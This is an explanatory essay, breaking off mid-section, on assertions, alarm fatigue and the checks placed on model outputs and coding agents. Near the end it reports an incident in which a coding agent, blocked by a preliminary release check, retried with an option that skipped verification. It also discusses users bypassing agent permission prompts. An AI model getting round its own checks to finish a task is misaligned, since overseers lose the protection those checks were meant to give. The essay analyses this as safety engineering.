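The second argument for disabling assertions is that a crash may hurt users more than the bug would. *Assertions in Production Code* (Bright, 2008) lists the usual complaints that stopping may be unacceptable, may lose data and looks unprofessional. Bright used to design flight controls for airliners, where engineers assume that any part can fail and the software constantly checks itself. A program that detects a fault can save the user's work, switch to a backup, restart from a known good state or enter a safe mode. Most of these complaints are therefore about how the program responds to a failed check, which a developer can change without removing the check.

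In *Assert in production*, the engineer dtornow argues that a program should crash when an assertion fails. By then the program is in a state its developers did not plan for, so nobody can predict what it will do next. A crash turns this into a failure that the rest of the system has to be able to handle anyway, because machines and networks fail too. The company Resonate follows this policy, and its server contains more than 200 assertions, each of which ends the process if it fails. As an example of letting a program continue instead, dtornow cites the Cloudbleed incident of 2017, in which the internet company Cloudflare kept serving web pages while a memory bug leaked sensitive data into them.

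This argument applies only when the system can recover in time. A NASA engineer told Regehr that some Mars landings had run with assertions off. A failed assertion would have rebooted the computer, and the spacecraft would have hit the ground before the reboot finished.

The Linux kernel developers make the best general case for a milder response to a failed check. The kernel macro `BUG_ON` stops the whole machine when a check fails, and Torvalds (2022), in *coding-style.rst*, wrote that the developers were trying to get rid of it for that reason. The kernel documentation's *Deprecated Interfaces, Language Features, Attributes, and Conventions* tells developers to use `WARN_ON`, which logs a warning, and to handle the "impossible" condition as gracefully as they can. Hildenbrand, in *coding-style.rst*, recommends a version that logs only the first failure, and a recovery path where reasonable.

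The kernel developers argue that the user, not the developer, should decide whether a machine crashes. A developer who writes a check in the kernel can't know whether it will run on a laptop with unsaved work or on a server with three replacements ready. Administrators who prefer a crash can configure the kernel to stop on any warning. Limiting a check that crashes the machine to debug builds doesn't always protect ordinary users. Hildenbrand notes that one such macro can still crash their machines because distributions such as Fedora ship with the debug option on.

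Regehr gives a reason to keep some of the kernel's `BUG_ON` calls, which numbered more than 11,000 at the time. The macro stops the machine without writing unsaved data to disk, so the user loses recent work but the kernel doesn't overwrite good files with corrupted data. If the kernel logged the error and continued, an attacker might be able to exploit the corrupted state. A warning is therefore a safe substitute only if the code that follows can handle the failed condition. The kernel's policy also gives little support for disabling assertions, because `WARN_ON` still tests the condition and reports the failure.

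### Assertions that are wrong

An assertion can itself contain the bug, and may then stop a program that has nothing else wrong with it. This is a false rejection, and stopping the program is the most drastic response to a failed check. Developers who distrust their assertions may prefer to switch them off before release.

Cro answers that a false assertion does harm even when it is off, because programmers still read it. Suppose a function begins by asserting that every item has already been started. In production this is sometimes untrue, but nobody finds out because the check is off. Another programmer reads the assertion, relies on it and adds an operation that is dangerous for an unstarted item. The tests still pass because they never include such an item, and the program now has a security hole. If the assertion had been on, it would have failed in production before anyone relied on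 it.

This reply assumes that somebody will see the failure and correct the assertion, and users have to put up with the crashes until then. For programs where crashing would be worse than continuing, Cro accepts assertions that log the failure instead, provided that someone reads the log. Cro objects to switching assertions off completely because then nothing can reveal the false assumption.

In *GotW #97 Solution*, Sutter describes another compromise for C++. A function asserts that an argument is not zero and then, on the next line, returns an error code if it is zero. In testing, the assertion stops the program and exposes the bug. In a release build without assertions, the second line prevents the worst consequences. The developer has to write the condition twice, and unless the second line also logs the error, nobody learns that the bug reached production.

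### Studies of assertions and defects

Researchers have tried to measure whether assertions improve software, mostly by comparing code that has many with code that has few. *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball, 2006) examined two Microsoft components whose developers used assertions systematically. Files with a higher density of assertions had a significantly lower density of faults. But according to *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* (Chang, 2009), the researchers also found that the engineers who used assertions well tended to be well trained and experienced. Those engineers might have written better code even without assertions.

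In 2015, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues extended the comparison to 69 popular C and C++ projects in *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*. After controlling for the amount of code added to each function and the number of developers who had worked on it, they found that functions with one assertion had slightly fewer defects than functions with none. Further assertions made no appreciable difference.

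The same researchers later found a fault in their tool. It used a header line in the version history to identify which function a change belonged to, but when a programmer added a new function, that line often named the function above it. They corrected the tool and reran the analysis in *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects*. The benefit disappeared, and functions with more assertions now had very slightly more defects. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of a general effect.

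In *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, Kochhar and Lo (2017) studied 185 Java projects and found a small benefit, associating the first assertion in a method with a 3.2% reduction in defects and each additional one with 1.3%. However, they extracted method names with the same version-history command as the original study, so their data may contain the same errors. In *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code*, Counsell, Hall and colleagues found no clear relationship between assertions and defects in the test code of two telecommunications systems. In the first system, 8.7% of methods were defective with or without assertions. In the second, 13.8% of methods with assertions were defective, compared with 11.2% of those without. Assertions in test code check the results of tests, so these findings are weak evidence about assertions in a running program.

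Correlations like these can mislead in either direction. Assertions may look useful because experienced programmers write more of them and also write fewer bugs. They can also look harmful, since programmers add them when fixing bugs. In their original study, Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 bug fixes that had added assertions and found that the assertion supported the fix in 48 of them. More importantly, none of these studies compared the same program in production with its assertions on and off, which is the choice a developer has to make.

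Evidence about the bugs that assertions catch is more direct. In an experiment cited by Casalnuovo and colleagues, Shrestha and others planted faults in Java programs. Java's built-in error detection found 11% of the faults, and assertions found 53% of the rest. Regehr describes a single assertion in Mozilla's code that 66 different bugs had triggered. About half of those bugs could have led to a crash that an attacker could exploit, but only with specially crafted input, so ordinary use would probably not have revealed them. Much of this benefit is available before release, however, so the case for leaving assertions on in production rests on the bugs that tests miss. Google (2024), for example, first enabled the hardened library in its tests, which exposed hundreds of bugs before the checks reached production.

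### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two identical units with the same software, one active and one on standby.

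The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had developed it for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster, so the number was too large and the conversion failed. The calculation was useless by then, because it belonged to a function that aligned the unit before launch. Engineers had let that function run for about 40 seconds into flight to make an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown easier to restart.

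Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and believed the other three could not grow too large. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory. Saving processor time therefore contributed to the accident, although the engineers did this by leaving out error-handling code, not by switching off an assertion.

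The software detected the failed conversion. Its specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit shut down for the same reason within a tenth of a second. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and aerodynamic load broke the rocket apart.

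According to the board, the decision to shut down the processor proved fatal. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, where shutting down the broken unit is sensible because the other will probably still work. But a software bug affects both units, and a computer can't restart and recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight. The board also recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). ESA (1996) then announced changes to the unit, including keeping the processor running when it detects a fault.

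The accident is strong evidence against an automatic shutdown, since the unit could have continued with a wrong number that nothing in flight needed. It is weaker evidence for always continuing, because if the error had been in the orientation itself, a unit that kept sending its best estimate might also have steered the rocket off course. The main computer also lacked an effective check of its own, and so accepted diagnostic data as measurements. Such a check could have detected the problem, but both units were off, so the computer would have had no good data to use instead.

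### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare passes web traffic between visitors and its customers' sites, and one of its services scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads its list of features from a file that Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the program had a limit of 200 features because it reserved memory in advance. This was well above the roughly 60 features it normally used.

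At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file then began returning duplicate rows, which pushed the file over the limit. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy (the program that handles their traffic) to a new one, so the bad file reached both proxies.

The new proxy, written in Rust, got an error when it checked the number of features. The code called `unwrap`, which returns a value if there is one and otherwise stops the running thread with a panic. Visitors to the affected sites saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while other customers noticed nothing.

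The cause was hard to find because the database change reached only part of the system at first, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers initially suspected an attack. At 13:05, they moved two internal services to the old proxy because its failure did less damage. At 14:24, they stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic with an earlier version of the file. The last services recovered at 17:06.

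The limit correctly rejected a faulty file. The damage came from how the system responded, so loosening the check would have been the wrong lesson. dtornow argues that the crash was acceptable too, and that the real problem was that the system couldn't recover. But restarting a program doesn't help if it reads the same bad file again, just as switching to a second unit with the same bug didn't help Ariane 5.

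The old proxy did less harm overall, but its wrong scores looked normal, and runtime checks should prevent that kind of silent failure. A program that rejected the new file, raised an alert and kept using the previous one could have avoided both outcomes. Bot detection would have been slightly out of date, but traffic would have continued. Cloudflare's listed remedies include treating the configuration files it generates as carefully as user input, adding switches to turn features off globally, and reviewing how each part of the proxy responds to errors.

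### Four responses to one condition in C++26

C++26, the 2026 version of the C++ standard, separates the condition an assertion tests from what happens when that condition is not met. The programmer writes the condition in the code as a contract, and the build options normally select one of four evaluation semantics.

| Semantic | Does the program test the condition? | What happens if it is false? |
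|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | The program continues |
| Observe | Yes | The program calls a handler, which can log the failure, and then continues |
| Enforce | Yes | The program calls the handler and then terminates |
| Quick-enforce | Yes | The program terminates immediately without calling the handler |

The four options match positions in the debate. Ignore is like turning assertions off in C, and observe is like the kernel's warnings. Enforce is what dtornow recommends. Quick-enforce suits security checks because it adds little code and, after a failed check, runs nothing more in a program whose memory may already be corrupt. Unlike Zig's fastest modes, none of the four lets the compiler assume that an untested condition is true.

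Separating checking from enforcement lets a team introduce an assertion gradually. The team can observe a new condition in production, correct it if it fails on valid cases, and enforce it later. With only an on-off switch, the team would have to either turn the assertion on and risk a crash, or leave it off and learn nothing from it.

The standard doesn't settle which response is right. A team can still choose ignore, which leaves Cro's objection in place, or observe, which still runs code written on the assumption that the condition holds. The standard also gives library authors no way to require in their code that a particular condition always be enforced. Whoever builds the program makes that choice, much as the kernel developers leave the decision to crash to the user.

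### Why a check on a model's output is not an assertion

A model can produce a wrong output even when the surrounding code is correct. This happens 500 times a month in the invoice example, and fixing bugs in that code can't prevent it. A check for these outputs is therefore closer to input validation, which tests data from outside the program, than to an assertion. Sutter warns against using assertions to test whether a user has typed valid input or a remote computer is available, and Bright also excludes user input from the definition of an assertion. Neither side of the debate proposes removing input validation from released software.

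To classify a check, a developer can ask whether the condition could be false in a program without bugs.

| Condition in the invoice pipeline | Could it be false without a bug? | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| The net amount and tax that the model read add up to the total | Yes, the model may have misread a figure | Input validation |
| The supplier database returned an answer | Yes, the database may be down | Error handling |
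| No record that failed a check has reached the payment step | No | Assertion |
| No step has made more attempts than its limit allows | No | Assertion |

Assertions like the last two would help with faults that a check on the output can't detect. For example, an assertion that no attempt follows a successful test would have exposed the faulty loop in Digibee's earlier tool the first time it occurred, instead of leaving it to show up in the bill.

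The best argument for crashing when one of these assertions fails is that the program is then in an unknown state. That argument doesn't apply to the model's outputs. If the check runs before anything uses an output, the program is still in a known state after a rejection, so it can discard the output and continue with other invoices. If the check crashed the process instead, one odd document could stop work on all of them. A failed assertion also always indicates a bug, either in the program or in the assertion, whereas only 15% of rejections in the invoice example involve a wrong output. A pipeline therefore needs a graded response to rejections, with halting as just one of the options.

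The argument about overhead also changes. Code that checks a format or adds up three numbers takes about as little compute as a light assertion, so switching it off gains little. A model acting as judge is more like a heavy assertion, because each verdict needs another model call. A team may have good reason to run the judge on only some outputs, but it can't estimate the judge's overhead from the 0.30% that Google measured.

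Cro's argument about false assumptions applies to AI agents too. If a team disables the check that every invoice has a supplier, programmers may keep writing code that assumes it does. With an agent, that assumption will certainly be false sometimes, because the model will keep making mistakes. Teams may still disable such checks, but more likely because of repeated false alarms than because of any argument about assertions.

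Python, which many developers use to build agents, skips `assert` statements without warning when someone starts the program with `-O`. A check on a model's output should therefore be an `if` statement that raises an error, which will still run. The opposite mistake is to check a model's output with an assertion that always runs, such as Rust's `assert!`, which turns an expected error into a crash.

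Data that moves between steps is harder to classify. Once a check has confirmed that an invoice's total is a number, the next step could reasonably assert the same thing, since any failure would mean that the record had bypassed the check. But the supplier's name may still be wrong if the check didn't verify it, so a later step should treat a name with no match in the supplier database as bad input rather than as a bug. Cloudflare's engineers trusted a file because their own system had produced it, and developers can make the same mistake with text written by a model in their own pipeline.

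## How repeated false alarms lead people to ignore or disable checks

When a pipeline refers a rejected output to a person, the check is only as useful as that person's response. Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after many false ones. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists alarms that are true but clinically irrelevant among the causes of alarm fatigue.

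People with alarm fatigue may react late, disregard some alarms or switch the alarm off. If they disregard half of all alarms without knowing which ones are false, they also miss about half of the real problems the alarm detects. If they switch it off, they miss all of them, although somebody can later find the changed setting. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes a less visible response among intensive care nurses, who may leave an alarm on but reset its limits to a range that is unsafe for the patient.

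Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the term "disuse" for the neglect or underuse of automation. They found that disuse often results from false alarms, and that designers often cause these by ignoring the base rate when balancing false alarms against misses. They also described the opposite problem, "misuse", in which people rely too much on automation and stop monitoring it.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

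Axelsson had to guess how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate for his argument about intrusion detection. Psychologists have measured people's tolerance for false alarms in the laboratory, though not with security officers.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of them or none.

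Unreliable alarms also slow people down. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people mostly reacted quickly to warnings with high precision and slowly to those with low precision. At intermediate precision, reactions split into a fast group and a slow group.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants had other work to do while an alarm indicated whether each container of product was faulty. In every group, the alarm detected 80% of faulty containers and went off for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, so the alarm's precision ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.

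In the first experiment, participants could not verify an alarm before responding. By the second half of the experiment, they acted on about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and on almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. In the second experiment, they could look up the container's true condition, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. The fourth experiment added another task. The table shows the most common response to an alarm.

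| Situation | 10% of alarms true | 30% or 50% true | 70% true | 90% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way to verify | Ignore | Varied between people | Act | Act |
| Verification possible | Verify | Verify | Verify | Act |
| Verification possible, one more task | Ignore | Verify | Act | Act |

When participants could verify alarms, the cry-wolf effect, the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones, almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, participants verified most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. When nine in ten were true, they often acted without verifying and were right 87% of the time. In the third experiment, verification took about 14 seconds, but participants still verified most alarms unless 90% were true.

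Verification took time from other work. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, participants completed about 19% fewer of their other tasks than participants in comparable groups in the first experiment. When participants had a third task to do, they went back to ignoring most alarms when only 10% of alarms were true.

These were short experiments with students, who knew how reliable the alarm was and lost as many points for a miss as for a false alarm. They are better evidence that precision and the chance to verify affect behavior than of the exact point at which a nurse or an accountant would stop responding.

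False alarms could still make a check much less useful. In the invoice example, 15% of rejections are real errors. Suppose the pipeline sends every rejection to an accountant who can't verify them and acts on 16%, as participants did when 10% of alarms were true. If the check detects 90% of errors, only about 14% of errors would be corrected. Now suppose a looser check detects 80% of errors but wrongly rejects only 0.35% of correct outputs. About 70% of its rejections would be real errors, and participants acted on almost every alarm at that level, so nearly 80% of errors would be corrected. An accountant with the original invoice on screen is closer to the participants in the second experiment, who could verify alarms. But the five original checks produce 2,925 rejections a month, or about 140 per working day, and an accountant may not verify that many.

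False alarms from one check may also make people less responsive to others. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) warns that if an air traffic control system often gives false collision warnings, controllers may disregard other warnings that use the same sound. A pipeline that sends all its rejections to one queue with the same label carries a similar risk. If a single length limit causes 300 of the 495 false rejections at one invoice step, only 15% of the rejections in that step's queue are correct. Removing the limit would raise this to 32%, giving reviewers more reason to take a rejection for an incorrect total seriously.

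### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors are the best-documented case of excessive alarms. Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors, at 77 beds, produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

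Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms of six types for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Two people separately reviewed a sample of 300 and agreed 95% of the time. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the recordings, accounted for 45% of the reviewed alarms, so the overall figure may not be typical of individual patients. But *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites earlier studies in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false.

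The share of false alarms also depended on the kind of alarm. About 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood, were false, compared with 97% of alarms for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. A nurse who judged every heart alarm by the average would therefore underestimate how often the most urgent one, ventricular fibrillation, is real.

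Some of the noise came from the hospital's settings. The manufacturer had set the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm to appear as silent text, but the hospital had made it audible. It sounded 4,361 times that month, and 94.8% of these alarms were false. Even the true ones required no action, because the guidelines don't recommend treating that rhythm. The hospital could have lowered the alarm's severity without changing what it detected.

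Other settings did not fit the individual patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. The monitor produced 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. Drew and colleagues note that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the irregular-heartbeat alarm to silent text.

Nurses also lacked an easy way to verify some alarms. The monitors recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity, and the reviewers could judge 94% of the alarms from these alone, but the bedside screen displayed only two. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, movement or other interference had distorted all but one view, which was often not on the screen. A nurse looking at the screen could therefore have mistaken a patient brushing their teeth for one who was dying. The experiments by Manzey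 and colleagues suggest that displaying the clear view might help even if the number of false alarms stayed the same.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded, so their study shows the conditions for alarm fatigue but not its effects. Some evidence of harm comes from investigations of deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. A single case cannot show how often this happens or how many deaths fewer alarms would prevent.

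A hospital ward may be quiet because its alarms are switched off. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* recorded 227 alarms from patients' monitors in Rio de Janeiro, but only ten were for abnormal heart rhythms, because most of the rhythm alarms were not enabled. A hospital that judged its progress only by the number of alarms would wrongly count this as a success.

### The Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 of the 126 people on board. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, later testified that the crew had set some of the rig's gas detectors to "inhibited". The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) says that detectors in this mode reported gas to the control panel without sounding an alarm,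 so that false alarms would not wake sleeping crew members. Managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning", Williams told investigators, according to Claims Journal (2010). PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reported that the system had been disabled for a year.

"Disabled" is too strong for what happened to the alarm system on the Deepwater Horizon. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* argues that an inhibited alarm still sounded for the officers on the bridge, and that inhibiting it only stopped the system from waking everyone automatically. The Coast Guard's report differs on whether an inhibited detector made a sound, but it confirms that the bridge received several gas alarms before the explosions. The rig's owner, Transocean, also released statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, according to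 Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

Because the automatic alarm was inhibited, someone had to decide to sound the general alarm. The crew's procedures required this once two gas detectors had activated, but they did not do it. The Coast Guard suggests that a visit by company executives may have contributed to this. An officer on the bridge knew of several gas alarms but did not shut down the engines, which could ignite the gas, because she had no training or procedure for doing so. Shutting them down was also risky because the rig needed power to stay above the well.

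An automatic alarm might not have saved the eleven people who died, because they were last seen on or near the drill floor or in a pump room, not asleep in their cabins. The case is therefore stronger evidence that people inhibit alarms to avoid disturbance than that this setting caused the deaths.

The crew had also bypassed a system that could shut down the control panel for the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal the well. Raised air pressure inside the panel was meant to keep flammable gas away from its electrical parts. If someone opened the panel's doors and the pressure fell, the system cut the power and the crew had to restart the panel. They bypassed the system to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. The rig's chief electrician testified that a colleague had said the system had "been in bypass for five years" and that the company's whole fleet ran that way.

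For those five years, the bypass saved work and did no visible harm. But if gas had entered the panel, nothing would have cut the power automatically. The investigators could not establish exactly what ignited the gas, so they don't know whether the bypass played a part. A system that warned the crew of low pressure, or waited briefly before cutting the power, might have caused fewer interruptions and kept the protection, but the Coast Guard did not test either option.

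### Permission prompts for coding agents

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Unlike alarms, these prompts appear whether or not anything seems wrong. The agent waits for an answer, so users can't simply ignore a prompt, but they can approve a command without reading it. This can easily become a habit because most of the commands are safe.

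Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful user would also approve nearly every safe command. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, though a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

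A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. During each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The check used in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, although testers who approved prompts quickly may also have reached 50 sooner. Even the early figure was low, so fatigue during the session explains only part of the problem. The testers may already have had the habit of approving prompts, or they may have cared less because they were not working on their own projects, in which case people protecting their own files could do better.

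Many users go further and remove prompts altogether. According to Anthropic:

- 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.
- 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically.

Some of these rules are much broader than they look. About 5% of users allow every shell command, and another 43% have rules such as one that approves anything run through Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, such a rule leaves the agent nearly as free as it would be with no check. A user might write it after approving dozens of harmless scripts, and would still see prompts for other commands, which would make the check appear to be working.

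People tire of prompts because nearly all of them are for harmless actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions that need review and one is dangerous. Manual mode interrupts the user 1,000 times, and a user as attentive as the testers has about a 14% chance of stopping the dangerous action. At the rates Anthropic measured, auto mode would block about four harmless actions and have an 83% to 89% chance of stopping the dangerous one. It normally asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

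Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the product.

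An automatic check is not always better than a person. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code's auto mode is arguably a step backward for users who carefully review every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on tasks such as cleaning up files and restarting services, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions. Automatic checks should be compared with how carefully users actually review prompts, which depends partly on how many prompts they see.

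### Workload and deadlines

People may also disable checks because of deadline pressure. A team that has to release software tonight might skip an hour-long check even if the check has never raised a false alarm. Making the check faster might remove that incentive, but reducing its false alarms would not.

Experiments by Manzey and colleagues provide indirect support. When participants had an extra task, they verified fewer alarms, and they ignored most alarms if only 10% were correct. The researchers also cite Bliss and Dunn's earlier finding that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect. But neither result concerns people switching off a check to meet a deadline. Participants in the plant simulation could ignore an alarm but could not disable it.

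People gave undisturbed sleep and fewer unnecessary shutdowns as reasons for disabling alarms on the Deepwater Horizon. Anthropic reports that fatigue from permission prompts was pushing engineers at the software company Gusto toward bypassing the checks entirely. These accounts suggest that frequent interruptions lead people to disable or bypass checks, but they leave open whether deadlines also play a role. To separate the effects of interruptions and deadlines, a team could record when people skip or disable each check and compare those dates with the team's release schedule, how long the check takes and its recent false alarms.

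An agent can also bypass a check because it blocks the agent's task. Anthropic gives an example, adapted from its incident log, in which a command to release software failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skipped verification. Anthropic's auto mode is designed to block such retries. The agent needed only access to that option, not a deadline or a history of false alarms. Making checks more precise therefore won't solve this problem in a pipeline that lets an agent change or skip its own checks.

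### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Ignoring alarms can be sensible when many of them are false. Getty and colleagues found that their participants' strategies were close to optimal for the experiment's rewards and penalties. In the first plant simulation, ignoring every alarm gave the most correct decisions whenever fewer than half were true. If 30% are true and there is no way to tell which, someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. In the group with 30% true alarms, participants who answered only some of them answered 47% on average. Someone who picked that share at random would be right only 51% of the time.

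People may therefore respond to alarms too often as well as too rarely. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* summarizes research in which people kept relying on an unreliable aid when they would have done better without it. Telling staff to take every alarm seriously can make this worse if most alarms are false and staff have other important work.

But the best response depends on how much harm a miss does, and the plant simulation gave misses and false alarms the same penalty. In Drew and colleagues' study, the monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 of the alarms marked true episodes lasting at least 30 seconds. A nurse who ignored all 3,861 would have been right more than 99% of the time, but would have missed life-threatening emergencies in six patients.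 Manzey and colleagues likewise call ignoring alarms a rational choice under some conditions, but not from the standpoint of safety.

Alarms can sometimes be removed without losing important ones. One of the San Francisco units used an alarm for changes in part of the heart signal that can indicate poor blood supply. The medical criterion requires the change to last at least a minute, but 91% of the 6,196 alarms ended sooner. Waiting a minute before sounding the alarm would have eliminated those and kept every one that lasted long enough, though staff would have learned of each a minute later. The same delay would be dangerous for ventricular fibrillation, which needs immediate treatment.

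In other cases, fewer false alarms mean more misses, and people may then stop trusting the check when it reports no problem. In the second plant simulation, participants verified almost no all-clear signals when 2% of them were wrong, but about 40% when 7% were wrong. Loosening a check until it misses more errors could therefore mean that people review fewer rejected outputs but more accepted ones.

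This shift happens only if people find out about the misses. Participants in the plant simulation knew how often the all-clear was wrong, but an accountant may not learn that a check missed an invoice error until a supplier complains. The accountant sees false alarms immediately and spends time on each one. A team that adjusts its checks based on complaints will therefore tend to make them too loose, unless it also audits a sample of the outputs that passed.

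## Choosing the response to a failed check: warn, repair, re-ask, escalate or halt

A team can stop a check from interrupting people by loosening it, or by keeping it as it is and changing what the pipeline does when an output fails. There are five basic responses, and a pipeline can combine them, for example by re-asking once and then sending the output to a person.

| Response | What the pipeline does | Cost and delay | Failures it suits |
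|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Logs the failure or tells someone, and uses the output anyway | Almost none | Doubtful rejections and faults that do little harm |
| Repair | Changes the output with code and checks it again | Milliseconds, plus the work of writing the repair | Faults of form with only one possible correction |
| Re-ask | Calls the model again with the error message | One model call, usually seconds | Faults the model can correct with the information it has |
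| Escalate | Holds the output until a person decides | Minutes of someone's time, and often hours of waiting | Uncertain cases where an error would be expensive |
| Halt | Discards the output and stops the work that depends on it | Lost work, and no result until someone steps in | Failures that nothing else can fix, or that make continuing dangerous |

A halt need not stop the whole program. It can withhold one value, drop one invoice or end the process.

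### On-fail settings in current frameworks

Guardrails AI, a library of validators for model outputs, has the most explicit list of responses to a failed check. Its *Error and Remediation* describes seven "on-fail actions", and the library's documentation shows what most of them do when a validator rejects the text "damn you!".

| Action | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `noop` | Returns "damn you!" and logs the failure | Warn |
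| `fix` | Returns "you!" | Repair |
| `reask` | Asks the model for a new text | Re-ask |
| `fix_reask` | Tries "you!" and re-asks if that fails too | Repair, then re-ask |
| `filter` | Leaves out the field that failed and keeps the others | Halt for one field |
| `refrain` | Returns nothing | Halt for one output |
| `exception` | Raises an error | Halt, unless the program catches the error |

Developers set the action for each validator separately, so one pipeline can repair dates and halt on unknown bank accounts. None of the seven actions refers an output to a person, so developers have to write that step themselves in the code that catches the exception. Guardrails AI recommends exceptions for complex applications because the program can then choose what to do based on which validators failed.

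DSPy, a framework for building pipelines of model calls, used to offer two checks of different severity, `Assert` and `Suggest`, introduced in *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023). Both re-ask the model after a failure, so neither is an assertion in the strict sense. If the retries run out, `Assert` halts the pipeline, while `Suggest` logs a warning and continues. In one test, these checks raised the share of quizzes in the correct JSON format from 37.6% to 98.8%.

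According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, `BestOfN` and `Refine` replace `Assert` and `Suggest` as of version 2.6. `BestOfN` runs a step up to N times and returns the first output whose score reaches a threshold. If none does, it returns the highest-scoring one. A developer who replaces `Assert` with `BestOfN` therefore loses the halt, and has to test the returned output again to restore it.

Pydantic AI, an agent framework from the makers of the Pydantic library, re-asks by default. Pydantic's *Retries* describes separate retry budgets for tool calls and for the final answer. Each defaults to one retry, and the framework raises an error when a budget runs out. A tool's count resets after each successful call, so a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail many times without exhausting a budget of one. For a failure that retrying can't fix, the tool can raise `ToolFailed`,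 which reports the failure to the model without requesting another attempt. It can also raise `ApprovalRequired` to request a person's approval, depending on the call's arguments.

Other frameworks have different defaults. After two failed retries of a tool call, LangChain's retry component passes the error to the model and lets the agent continue, unless the developer chooses to stop it. OpenAI's guardrails library also lets the agent continue by default after rejecting a forbidden tool call with a message, but a single setting makes it halt instead. The same failed call can therefore stop an agent in one framework and only send the model a message in another, so developers need to look up the default before relying on it.

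### Warnings the model reads and disregards

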